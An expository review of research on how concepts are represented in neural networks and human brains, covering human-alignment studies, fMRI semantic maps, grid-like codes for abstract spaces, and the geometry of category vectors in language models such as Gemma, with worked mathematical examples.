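Neural networks can apparently sort photographs into sensible classes while relying largely on visual cues. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, derived sparse, non-negative dimensions for a small set of networks that classify photographs. Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, but most concerned how things look, whereas people's mostly concerned what things are. Even dimensions that seemed to match a human one were less consistent and only approximated the property in question.

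*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a network's size and design had little effect on how well it agreed with human choices, while its training data and objective mattered more. The networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. A linear transformation (a fixed rule for stretching, rotating and mixing the coordinates) learned from one set of human judgements also improved agreement on two other sets. The networks may therefore already contain much of the information people use, but weight it differently.

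### Concepts inferred from definitions

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined language models' internal activations instead of collecting their choices. They gave Llama 3 70B a few pairs of descriptions and words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. They used the activations from which the model produces "moon" as its representation of the concept. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of single words such as "bat".

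The model named 79.5 per cent of the THINGS objects exactly with one example pair and 89.5 per cent with 24. The arrangement of the concepts also became more stable. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare it with the arrangement formed after 120 examples, and the correlation rose from 0.80 with one example to 0.97 with 24, although the examples were about other objects.

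To test whether the model was just looking up words, the researchers paired the description being tested with a false label, such as a random string. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word despite the false label. The other concepts evidently affect the answer, though the model could also have inferred from them that the task calls for ordinary English words.

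The researchers used the similarities between these representations to predict the human choices in THINGS, and got 52.4 per cent right. FastText, an older system of the same kind as Word2Vec, got 43.5 per cent. Another older kind of embedding, with a separate list of numbers for each sense of a word, got 49.7 per cent. Llama did better than these older methods, but they achieved most of its advantage over guessing without a large language model. It was also well below the human ceiling of 67.2 per cent.

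### Smelling a flower and moving a torso

Comparisons of the THINGS objects can miss gaps in a model's knowledge, because people can compare many objects without thinking about how they smell or what it takes to handle them. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked about such properties one at a time in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on 18 properties, with the same instructions as human raters. Seven of the properties, such as how exciting or how easy to picture something is, don't refer to a particular sense or movement. Six are sensory, such as how much we experience a flower by smelling it. The other five are about actions with parts of the body, such as the torso.

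For each property, the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. They found no such shortfall in 16 of 28 combinations of model and non-sensorimotor property, but in only 4 of 24 for sensory properties and 2 of 20 for motor ones. GPT-4 did best, with no shortfall for 7 of 7 non-sensorimotor properties, 4 of 6 sensory ones and 2 of 5 motor ones.

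The researchers also used representational similarity analysis to compare how the models and people arranged the words relative to one another. For OpenAI's models, the correlation with individual people was only about 0.02 lower for sensory properties than for non-sensorimotor ones, but about 0.21 lower for motor properties. For Google's models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both, and the two did not differ significantly. The decline from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor properties is therefore clearest in OpenAI's models, where most of it occurs between sensory and motor.

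The non-sensorimotor ratings came from one published set, the Glasgow Norms, and the sensory and motor ratings from another, the Lancaster Norms, so some of the gap could reflect different raters and questions. Comparing sensory with motor properties avoids this problem, but it is the one comparison on which the two companies' models disagree.

Models with visual training matched people better on properties related to vision. The visual training may explain this, but GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways.

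### Shared concepts or shared text

Language models learn from what people write, so some agreement is unsurprising. Memorisation seems unlikely to explain it, although both sets of norms are public and may have been in the training data. A model that had memorised the Lancaster Norms should also reproduce their motor ratings well, but the models reproduce those poorly. A model is also unlikely to have memorised millions of choices about triplets.

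A more serious explanation is that writers use words for similar things in similar ways, and models pick up the pattern. The older word embeddings support this, since they predict many of the choices in THINGS from word use alone. I don't think it follows that the models lack the concepts, because what an agent can do with a concept matters more than where it came from. Most people know aardvarks from books and pictures, and Xu, Peng and colleagues cite research in which people born with limited vision represent colour concepts much as sighted people do.

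The evidence on that question is thinner. Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with dozens of other open models and found that models whose concepts were arranged more like Llama's scored higher on a range of language and reasoning tasks (a correlation of 0.83). A good arrangement might help a model reason, but it is equally possible that larger, better-trained models improve at everything, including how they arrange concepts. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to disturb the arrangement inside one model and see whether its reasoning gets worse.

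### Do different networks converge on one geometry?

If a network trained on photographs and another trained on text arrange objects in the same way, shared text can't be the whole explanation. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks become more alike in this way as they grow, even across images and language, because they approach the same statistical model of reality.

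Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that much of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measured it. One common measure, centred kernel alignment, compares two networks' pairwise similarities and ranges from 0 to 1. If both networks contain only unrelated random numbers, the score is roughly d/(n + d), where n is the number of items and d is the number of coordinates in each network. With 1,000 items, the score is 0.09 for 100 coordinates and 0.5 for 1,000. Wider networks therefore score higher even when they have nothing in common.

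Depth has a similar effect when researchers report only the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the items in one network many times and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. A score that the shuffled data could easily produce counts as zero. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappears from measures of overall geometry, but agreement about which items are each other's nearest neighbours remains.

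Agents A and B agree on which item is nearest to each of the robin, sparrow, hammer and saw. But the hammer is 5 times as far from the robin as the sparrow is in agent A, and only 2.3 times as far in agent B. Gröger and colleagues found that real networks also agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances, even short ones.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two kinds of measure differ in more than scale. One compares which items are close neighbours, while the other compares the distances between all items. Since short distances don't converge either, the difference between comparing neighbours and comparing distances may matter more than the difference in scale.

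Agreement on neighbours doesn't show which properties the networks share. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions from networks of varied design and found that some recur across networks, from simple image statistics to meaningful properties. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision networks on 22,248 THINGS photographs, reducing each network's table of similarities to 50 non-negative dimensions. They matched the dimensions between networks and scored each by how reliably it recurred, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

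The highest score was 0.54, compared with a typical 0.84 when Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same network. Human raters could not interpret 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most shared ones, which were mostly about kinds of object. The more widely shared half of each network's dimensions also correctly predicted 42 per cent of human odd-one-out choices, against 37 per cent for the other half. But the unshared dimensions contributed just as much to each network's geometry, and the researchers call the convergence "far from complete".

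The researchers found no single cause for it. A network's design, size and accuracy made no reliable difference, nor did the choice among several large sets of training images. They suggest that the shared dimensions reflect the visual world itself. But people chose what to photograph and which tasks to train the networks for, and narrower training was associated with less sharing. In a separate comparison of four networks that differed only in their training images, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored just over 0.1.

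## Concepts mapped in the human brain

People's odd-one-out choices show how they compare objects, but not what happens in their brains. To study brain activity, researchers often use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small boxes, called voxels, and measures each one every second or two. In 2016 two teams used fMRI to look for a concept space. The first made an atlas of the kinds of words each part of the cortex responds to, and the second tested whether the brain represents an invented space of birds the way it represents a physical place.

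### Predicting a voxel from a story

Huth, de Heer and colleagues (2016), in *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*, played about two hours of autobiographical stories, ten in all, from *The Moth Radio Hour* to seven people in a scanner. Earlier studies had compared only a few conditions at a time, whereas stories cover many kinds of meaning. However, the words in a story are not arranged for comparison, so researchers need a statistical model to work out what each voxel responds to.

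The model represents each word as a list of numbers. To make a word's list, Huth and colleagues counted how often each of 985 common words, such as "above", "worry" and "mother", occurs within 15 words of it in a large collection of books, Wikipedia pages and Reddit comments. The rescaled counts are the word's coordinates. The lists for "month" and "week" correlate at 0.74, and those for "month" and "tall" at −0.22.

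For each voxel, the model predicts the signal at time t as a weighted sum:

ŷ(t) = Σ w(j, d) · xⱼ(t − d)

Here xⱼ(t − d) is the value of feature j for the words heard d seconds earlier, and w(j, d) is its weight. The delays are 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, because blood flow responds slowly. The researchers also included 41 features for the rate of speech and the sounds in it, so that they wouldn't mistake a response to sound for a response to meaning.

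This gives 1,026 features at four delays, or 4,104 weights per voxel, but only 3,737 time points to fit them to. Ordinary regression could then fit almost any signal, including pure noise. Huth and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which minimises

Σ (y(t) − ŷ(t))² + λ Σ w²

where y(t) is the measured signal and λ sets how strongly the second term penalises large weights. With a single feature, the best weight is Σxy / (Σx² + λ). If the feature takes the values 1, −1, 2 and −2 while the signal is 2, −1, 3 and −4, the weight is 17/10 = 1.7 without a penalty and 17/20 = 0.85 with λ = 10. More data would increase both sums but not λ, so a real effect can overcome the penalty while a chance one tends to stay small.

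To test the models, the researchers played each person a new ten-minute story twice, averaged the two responses, and correlated the average with the predicted signal over 290 time points. The models predicted responses in large parts of the temporal, parietal and prefrontal cortex. The published map of one listener's scores uses a scale that ends at a correlation of 0.6, which corresponds to 36 per cent of a voxel's variance explained. The lowest scores that count as significant may be due to chance, because the significance test treats the time points as independent. fMRI signals change slowly, so chance correlations can be larger than the test assumes.

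### Four axes and 140 areas

Huth and colleagues took the 10,000 best-predicted voxels in each person and ran a principal component analysis on the voxels' weights. Stories about people might produce an axis about people regardless of what the brain does, so they used the principal components of the stories as a baseline. At least four components explained significantly more variance than this baseline in six of the seven listeners, and three did in the seventh.

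To interpret the components, the researchers placed 10,470 words in the same space, grouped them into 12 clusters with k-means and named the clusters by hand. The first component runs from words about people and social life to words about places, numbers and physical qualities. The second seems to separate words about perception from the rest. The third and fourth are less clear.

Combining the listeners' data into one atlas is difficult because no two brains have the same shape. The researchers used a model in which springs join the centre of each area to the centres of its neighbours. The springs have the same resting lengths in everyone but can stretch to fit each brain. Every point on the cortex belongs to the area with the nearest centre, so the areas form a Voronoi tessellation of the brain's surface rather than of a space of concepts.

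The atlas has 77 areas in the left hemisphere and 63 in the right that respond to meaning. Around the angular gyrus, a fold in the parietal lobe, areas that respond to visual, tactile and numeric concepts surround a core that responds to social, emotional and mental ones.

An atlas made from six people predicted the seventh person's brain signals only weakly from anatomy and a few landmarks. The correlations averaged below about 0.1, though the averages seem to include much cortex that doesn't respond to meaning. The full atlas did better at describing the individual maps it was built from, accounting for 37 to 47 per cent of their variance.

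### What the atlas can miss

The regression can find only distinctions that its word features contain. Each word has the same list of numbers in every sentence, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money have identical features. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (2024) reports recordings from single cells in the left prefrontal cortex of people listening to sentences and stories. The cells responded to particular meanings, and their combined activity predicted a word's broad category as the person heard it, which supports the idea behind the atlas. But their activity also depended on the sentence in which a word appeared, which suggests that the atlas's word features are too rigid.

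The measurements are also coarse. A voxel in this study was about 2 by 2 by 4 millimetres, enough to hold hundreds of thousands of neurons, and a storyteller says several words between one scan and the next. According to a blog post in Discover Magazine, the method might be able to distinguish someone thinking about "child" from someone thinking about "yellow", but distinguishing "yellow" from "blue" would be difficult.

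An area that looks blank may also carry meaning on a finer scale. *Top-down semantic predictions align phonetic neuronal dynamics in human superior temporal gyrus* (2026) reports recordings from tiny electrodes in the temporal lobes of three people with epilepsy. Groups of neurons there carried information about word meaning, although the nearest electrodes on the brain's surface detected no change in signal strength. Surface electrodes work differently from fMRI, but averaging over many neurons could hide information in either. The atlas also has a gap at the front of the temporal lobe, where fMRI signals are poor.

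The study had only seven subjects, two of whom co-wrote it. This weakens the claim that everyone's map is alike more than it weakens the individual models, since each person supplied two hours of data and a separate test. All seven grew up in Western industrial societies, so Huth and colleagues can't say how much of the similarity comes from innate brain structure and how much from shared experience.

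None of this shows that a person needs these areas to understand words. Brain damage offers a rough test of that, and some studies of patients suggest that word meaning depends mainly on the left hemisphere, whereas the atlas is nearly symmetrical. Huth and colleagues suggest that stories engage the right hemisphere more than the single words and short phrases used in most studies. It is also possible that the right hemisphere responds to meaning without being essential for understanding it.

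### Grid cells

The bird experiment started from a discovery about navigation, the grid cell. This is a neuron in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, that fires whenever an animal reaches one of many regularly spaced places. These places are the corners of equilateral triangles that cover the whole floor. According to *The GridCAT*, a paper on software for analysing such signals, researchers first found grid cells in rats and later in a range of other mammals. In people, researchers can look for grid cells directly only in the rare patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

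An fMRI scanner can't pick out single cells, so researchers look for an indirect sign of grid cells. A triangular grid has three axes, which give six directions of travel, 60 degrees apart. In the first test of this kind, described by Discover Magazine, Christian Doeller and colleagues scanned 42 volunteers who "walked" around a virtual landscape, to see whether entorhinal activity rose and fell six times as the direction of movement went through a full turn.

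It isn't obvious that it should. If the firing places of many grid cells are shifted evenly relative to one another, the cells together cover the floor evenly, and their total activity is the same in every direction. Something has to break this evenness. Bin Khalid, Reifenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations*, simulated three possibilities:

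- Some grid cells also respond to the direction of movement, and their preferred directions line up with the grid's axes.
- Cells respond less when they fire repeatedly. Along an axis, a cell's firing places can be one grid spacing apart, but at 30 degrees to it they are at least √3 = 1.73 spacings apart. Movement along an axis therefore activates fewer cells more often.
- Neighbouring cells fire in similar places, so the cells in one voxel don't cover the floor evenly.

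The simulations favoured the first explanation, did not settle the second and gave little clear support to the third. The size of the effect varied by orders of magnitude and depended considerably on the path taken. For a space of birds, the first explanation would require cells that respond most strongly to particular combinations of change, such as the neck growing twice as fast as the legs.

### A space of birds

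In *Organizing Conceptual Knowledge in Humans with a Grid-like Code* (2016), Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens used pictures of birds that differed only in neck and leg length. Each bird can be plotted as a point on a plane, so a bird that gradually changes shape follows a path across it. Twenty-eight people trained for several hours, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *How the brain makes sense with mental maps* (2016). They learned that certain birds went with certain Christmas symbols.

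*Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* (2020) describes a trial in the scanner. The participant watched a bird change for one second, imagined it continuing to change in the same way for four more seconds, and then chose the symbol it would have reached. The direction of change, θ, depends on how much each feature changes. If the neck grows by 2 units and the legs by 1, the direction is about 27 degrees from the neck axis.

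Nobody knows in advance how a person's grid is oriented, so the analysis has to estimate it. The researcher first fits the signal with two waves that each repeat every 60 degrees, which together make a single shifted wave:

β₁ cos 6θ + β₂ sin 6θ = A cos 6(θ − φ)

Here A = √(β₁² + β₂²) is the strength of the pattern, and φ, the grid angle, is one-sixth of the angle of the point (β₁, β₂). If β₁ is 0.5 and β₂ is 0.87, that point lies at 60 degrees, so A is 1 and φ is 10 degrees. The signal should peak at 10, 70, 130, 190, 250 and 310 degrees.

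A can't be negative, so even pure noise produces a pattern of some strength. The researcher therefore estimates φ from some of the scans and checks in the others whether activity is higher in the six predicted directions. If the grid angle in the second set differs from the estimate, the measured effect shrinks by a factor of cos 6δ, where δ is the difference:

| Difference in grid angle | Effect that remains |
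|---|---|
| 0° | 100% |
| 5° | 87% |
| 10° | 50% |
| 15° | 0% |
| 30° | −100% |

If the data contain only noise, the differences are random and the effects average out to zero. A final check repeats the analysis for other symmetries, such as four or five peaks per turn, which a triangular grid wouldn't produce.

Constantinescu and colleagues found a sixfold signal in regions similar to those active in spatial navigation, including the entorhinal cortex. The signal was consistent between sessions, whether they were less than an hour or more than a week apart. Constantinescu (2016) warns in notes on the study's whole-brain map that its scores are probably biased upwards by about one standard deviation. The team used the map only to choose regions, and based its statistical tests on whether the grid angle agreed between scans.

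### Repeats and a failure

A close repeat comes from Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Periodic Computation in the Entorhinal-Hippocampal Circuit During Navigation*. Thirty-three people used buttons to lengthen or shorten two features of an invented object, a "Greeble", until it matched a prototype. They didn't know that the objects formed a space. The researchers estimated each person's grid angle from four sessions and tested it on the other four. In the right entorhinal cortex, only the sixfold pattern was significant:

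| Peaks per full turn | t(32) | p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 5 | −0.21 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 3.56 | 0.006 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.39 |

This comparison is biased towards the sixfold pattern, because the researchers measured all five symmetries in a cluster of voxels they had picked for its sixfold signal. The search that found the cluster is better evidence, because it covered the whole entorhinal cortex and corrected for the number of places examined.

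Zhang and colleagues also found a signal in the hippocampus that peaked three times over a full circle of directions. People's accuracy and efficiency at the task varied with direction in the same threefold pattern, in step with the signal. This links the signal to behaviour, but only by correlation.

Other teams have looked for the sixfold pattern in very different material. *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* (2023) reports the pattern for an invented space of molecules, and *Hippocampal-entorhinal cognitive maps and cortical motor system represent action plans* (2025) reports it for combinations of actions and their outcomes. Both studies used a form of representational similarity analysis, testing whether activity patterns are more alike when two directions differ by a multiple of 60 degrees. The study of vowels found a pattern that was not hexagonal.

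In *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, Ma and Kragel (2026) had people follow changes in how pleasant and how intense an emotion was, shown through faces or sequences of phrases. They report that a sixfold signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, carried over between faces and phrases.

The clearest failure concerns navigation, where the method was first used. The conference abstract *Failure to replicate detection of grid‐cell like representations in human fMRI* (Kransberg, Markus and colleagues, 2025) reports no sixfold signal in 64 adults scanned as they moved passively through a virtual room (t(63) = 0.19, p = 0.85). If the effect had been as large as in Zhang and colleagues' chosen cluster, we would expect a t of about 5. The participants were aged 18 to 78 and didn't steer themselves, which may have weakened the signal.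 The result suggests that the method is less dependable than the many positive reports imply, though it doesn't refute the bird study.

### Other causes of a sixfold signal

A sixfold signal could also come from eye movements. *Hexadirectional coding of visual space* (Nau, Navarro Schröder and colleagues, 2018) found one in the entorhinal cortex that followed the direction of people's gaze during a visual tracking task. People may move their eyes differently when a bird's neck grows than when its legs do, so the direction of change could be related to the direction of gaze. Researchers could check this by tracking eye movements and testing whether the signal in the bird task remains once they account for gaze.

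Mok and Love (2019), in *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells*, offer a different explanation, in which the brain has no special machinery for space. Their model learns clusters from whatever inputs it receives. When the inputs are spread evenly over a plane, as they are for an animal exploring a room, the clusters produce grid-like patterns. The patterns are less regular for concepts, which usually have more dimensions and leave much of the space empty. If they are right, an experiment that samples birds evenly might create the grid it finds. Real birds don't fill a plane evenly, and describing people's choices about everyday objects took 66 dimensions. Kim and Maguire (2019), in *Can we study 3D grid codes non-invasively in the human brain?*, point out that grid cell research has mostly been done in two dimensions.

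It is unclear whether people use the grid-like signal. In *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* (2025), people learned a task and then did a rotated version of it. A sixfold pattern in the parietal cortex also rotated, but more slowly than people's behaviour adapted, so it probably didn't cause their quick adjustment. Ma and Kragel found that signals related to distance in the emotion space predicted people's judgements from trial to trial, while the sixfold signal was independent of overt behaviour.

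More scans of the same kind can't show that grid cells produce the signal. *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* (2022) noted that evidence for grid-like responses in higher cortical areas came only from human fMRI, and called for recordings from single neurons, for example in people with epilepsy. If such a patient learned the bird space, a grid cell for it should fire at several bird shapes that form a triangular pattern when plotted by neck and leg length.

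## Word categories and their hierarchy in Gemma

Claims about concepts in neural networks can be more exact than claims about concepts in brains. The best-known claim is the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that a network represents concepts as directions that can be added together. It comes from work on word vectors. In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues reported that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is therefore roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Word use alone may produce this pattern. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) cites an argument that the pattern must appear if attributes such as gender control which words occur together.

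Researchers have since found similar directions inside language models. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) mentions one that separates true statements from false ones across many topics.

Pairs of words such as "king" and "queen" differ mainly in gender, but no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. Everyday categories also nest, so a robin is a bird and a bird is an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the linear representation hypothesis to such categories. The theory covers only a model's last step, in which it uses its final state to choose a word.

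### Which angles count

At that step, the model has a list of numbers λ for the text so far and a list γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. (Strictly, these are tokens.) The probability of the next word is

P(y) = exp(λ · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ · γ(y′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the dot products matter. If we double the first coordinate of every word and halve the first coordinate of λ, the model behaves exactly as before, but the angles between words change. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but after doubling they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. A right angle between two concepts therefore tells us nothing about the model until we have a reason to prefer one set of coordinates.

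Park and colleagues prefer coordinates in which concepts that can vary freely are perpendicular. A writer can change the language of a sentence without changing the sex of the person it describes, so the directions for language and sex should be at right angles. To approximate such coordinates, they "whiten" the vocabulary:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − γ̄)

Here γ̄ is the average word vector and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix, which measures how much the word vectors spread out in each direction. After whitening, the vectors spread out equally in all directions. The researchers rescale λ the opposite way, so the probabilities stay the same.

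This choice is part of the claim. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Any rescaling of this kind keeps straight lines straight but can change right angles.

### From a direction to a vector

In Park and colleagues' definition, adding the "animal" vector to the model's state must make animal words more likely without changing anything else that could vary independently. It must also keep the relative probabilities of different animal words the same. If it made mammals more likely relative to birds, the vector would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

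Adding v multiplies the odds of "dog" against "eagle" by exp(v · (g(dog) − g(eagle))). The second requirement, that these odds stay the same, is met only if v has the same dot product with g(dog) and g(eagle). The same argument applies to every pair of animal words, and to every pair of words that aren't animals. With a suitable choice of origin, the dot product for the non-animal words is zero.

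A direction has no particular length, because a push twice as long still raises the probability of animals. But the animal words now all reach the same point along the direction, and this gives it a natural length. If we end the vector v_w for category w at that point, then

v_w · g(y) = ‖v_w‖² if y belongs to w, and 0 if it does not.

Once the lengths of the concept vectors are fixed, we can add and subtract them. In this ideal version, every bird word scores the same on the bird vector, so the theory can't account for Rosch's typicality.

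Now take a narrower category z, such as mammal, inside w. Suppose its vector is an average of the mammal words. (The proof in the paper is more general.) Each of those words is also an animal word, so its dot product with v_w is ‖v_w‖², and so is that of their average. Therefore

v_w · (v_z − v_w) = ‖v_w‖² − ‖v_w‖² = 0

The step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the animal vector and, by similar reasoning, to the step from "organism" to "animal".

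The vectors for alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish should form a simplex, which is a triangle for three points and a tetrahedron for four. This assumes that the model can make fish more likely without changing the relative odds of mammal and bird. If the three vectors lay on one line, any shift along it would change those odds, so they must form a triangle. Each further alternative needs a new dimension for the same reason.

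An example with four words is enough to check all this. The animal vector is (1, 1, 1), and each kind of animal has one word, whose vector is also its category's vector. The last two columns show the change in each word's dot product with the model's state, which equals the change in its log-odds against "car".

| Word | Vector | Add "animal", (1, 1, 1) | Add (−1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog (mammal) | (3, 0, 0) | +3 | −3 |
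| eagle (bird) | (0, 3, 0) | +3 | +3 |
| trout (fish) | (0, 0, 3) | +3 | 0 |
| car | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The step from animal to mammal is (2, −1, −1), which is perpendicular to the animal vector (1, 1, 1) because their dot product is 0. The three kinds of animal form an equilateral triangle, and the animal vector meets its center at a right angle. Adding the animal vector makes every animal about 20 times as likely relative to the car (e³ ≈ 20.1) but doesn't change the odds of dog against eagle.

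The protection works in only one direction. The last column adds a third of the step from mammal to bird, which is also perpendicular to the animal vector. If all four words start out equally likely, this raises the total probability of an animal from 75 to 95 per cent, because "eagle" gains more than "dog" loses.

### Testing 957 WordNet categories

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words under broader and narrower terms. They looked for 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories in Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, each represented by 2,048 coordinates. They repeated the noun test on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, with similar results.

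For each category, the researchers looked for a direction along which its words score high and vary little. They fitted it to 70 per cent of the words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, so that "mammal" became a random collection of vectors, held-out members also scored close to 0. The words in a real category therefore seem to share something that the direction captures even in words left out of the fit.

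They also measured how the log-odds for pairs of words change when the model's state moves from one category towards another. The table gives the average change and the standard deviation across pairs.

| Step added | Change in that contrast | Narrower contrast | Change in narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
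| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the theory well. But the theory requires no change for any pair, and a standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds of a particular mammal against a particular reptile often change by a factor of three or more. The test is also a weak form of steering, because the effect of adding a vector at the last step is its dot product with the difference between the two words' vectors, regardless of the text. The table therefore describes the vocabulary vectors, not whether the model's earlier layers ever produce such a change.

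Park and colleagues expected related categories to have similar vectors, because "mammal" and "bird" both contain the animal vector. They did, and the similarity between such siblings disappeared when the vectors were shuffled. This is good evidence that the vectors reflect meaning, but it fits the exact theory less well than it seems to. In the four-word example, the mammal and bird vectors share (1, 1, 1) but are still perpendicular, because their other parts point away from each other. If the mammal vector scored zero on every bird word, it would be perpendicular to any average of bird words, and the researchers say their estimates are close to such averages. They checked for zeros using random words, which would mostly miss this problem. The real mammal vector probably scores above zero on bird words too, but lower than on mammal words.

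The main prediction was that a parent category's vector would be at a right angle to the step from the parent to its child. The cosines between the two were close to 0 for the WordNet nouns and verbs, but without whitening they were not. When the researchers replaced the parent with a random category, the cosines were far from 0, but this is a poor control. The step is then the child's vector minus the random category's vector, so even two unrelated vectors of equal length would give a cosine of −0.71.

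Shuffling was more revealing, because the shuffled categories also showed right angles. Park and colleagues explain why in an appendix. Suppose all word vectors are perpendicular to one another and have squared length d. If a parent category has N words, the average of their vectors has squared length d/N. The child category's average has a dot product of d/N with the parent's average, because all the child's words also belong to the parent. The difference between the two averages is therefore perpendicular to the parent's average, whatever the words mean.

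To get around this, they drew a separate 70 per cent sample of words for each category, so that the child's words no longer all belonged to the parent's sample. The real categories kept their right angles, while the shuffled ones moved to a cosine of around −0.2, which is about what sampling alone should produce. For perpendicular word vectors, I calculate −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.19 if it has three times as many. The real categories avoid this effect because their words share a common part, so a sample of animals still predicts where the missing animals lie.

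### Do nonsense categories look the same?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the right angles and simplices are trivial consequences of whitening and the large number of dimensions. They ran the original code on categories that should not show the pattern.

Five nonsense categories, each containing around a hundred unrelated objects, formed the same right angles and neat simplex as the animal categories. So did animal categories in a vocabulary of random, untrained vectors. In a set of emotion words, joy was roughly perpendicular to sadness, although the researchers had expected opposites to point in opposite directions.

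The mathematics explains most of this. Take two random vectors x and y of length 1 in n dimensions. Each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1/n, and the cosine is the sum of n products xᵢyᵢ. Each product has mean 0 and variance 1/n², so

mean of cos(x, y) = 0, variance of cos(x, y) = n · (1/n²) = 1/n

The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√n.

| Dimensions | Typical cosine |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 |
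| 100 | 0.10 |
| 2,048 | 0.022 |

In Gemma's 2,048-dimensional space, about 95 per cent of random pairs of directions lie within 2.5 degrees of a right angle. Such a space can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a network might store more concepts than it has coordinates, an idea called superposition.

Whitening makes a trained model's word vectors look random on average, even though they aren't. For k words in n dimensions, it fixes the sum of the squared dot products over all k² pairs at nk², regardless of what the model has learned. The average squared dot product is then n. The average squared length is also n, so if the words are about equally long, the average squared cosine is about n/n² = 1/n, the same as for random vectors. A particular pair can still be similar, but we learn nothing from finding that most pairs are nearly perpendicular.

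When every word's vector is perpendicular to every other, any grouping of words fits the theory. In the four-word example, we could invent a category that contains dog and trout but not eagle. Its vector is (1.5, 0, 1.5), which is perpendicular to the step from it to dog, (1.5, 0, −1.5). Golechha and colleagues make the same point with six letters divided into "bleggs" and "rubes". Their example adds the letters' vectors when it should average them, but the conclusion holds after correcting this.

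The simplices are even weaker evidence. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, which almost never happens by chance in thousands of dimensions. In the pictures, animal words gather at the corners, but the vectors were fitted to all the words shown. With more dimensions than words, such a fit can place almost any words at the corners, which would explain why untrained vectors gave the same picture.

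Golechha and colleagues are less convincing when they say that making opposites such as joy and sadness perpendicular rules out steering in both directions. A researcher can move from sadness to joy by adding the joy vector minus the sadness vector, as Park and colleagues do for plants and animals. The theory also doesn't require opposites to point in opposite directions. Joy and sadness are both emotions, so they might well share a component.

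Some of the original evidence holds up. Held-out words scored near 1 only when the category was real, and related categories had similar vectors only when the words kept their own vectors. The right angles found with separate samples also hold up, though they mainly repeat the finding about held-out words. Gemma's vocabulary contains WordNet's categories, but the right angles and simplices that gave the paper its title add little evidence of this.

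### A hierarchy from word counts

A hierarchy should also have an order, with broad distinctions more prominent than fine ones. Nava and Wyart derive this order from how often words appear near each other. They start from a matrix whose entry for words i and j is approximately

Mᵢⱼ = log [Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)]

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the two occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. The entry is zero if they occur together no more often than chance. For words in WordNet, the average entry falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them in the hierarchy.

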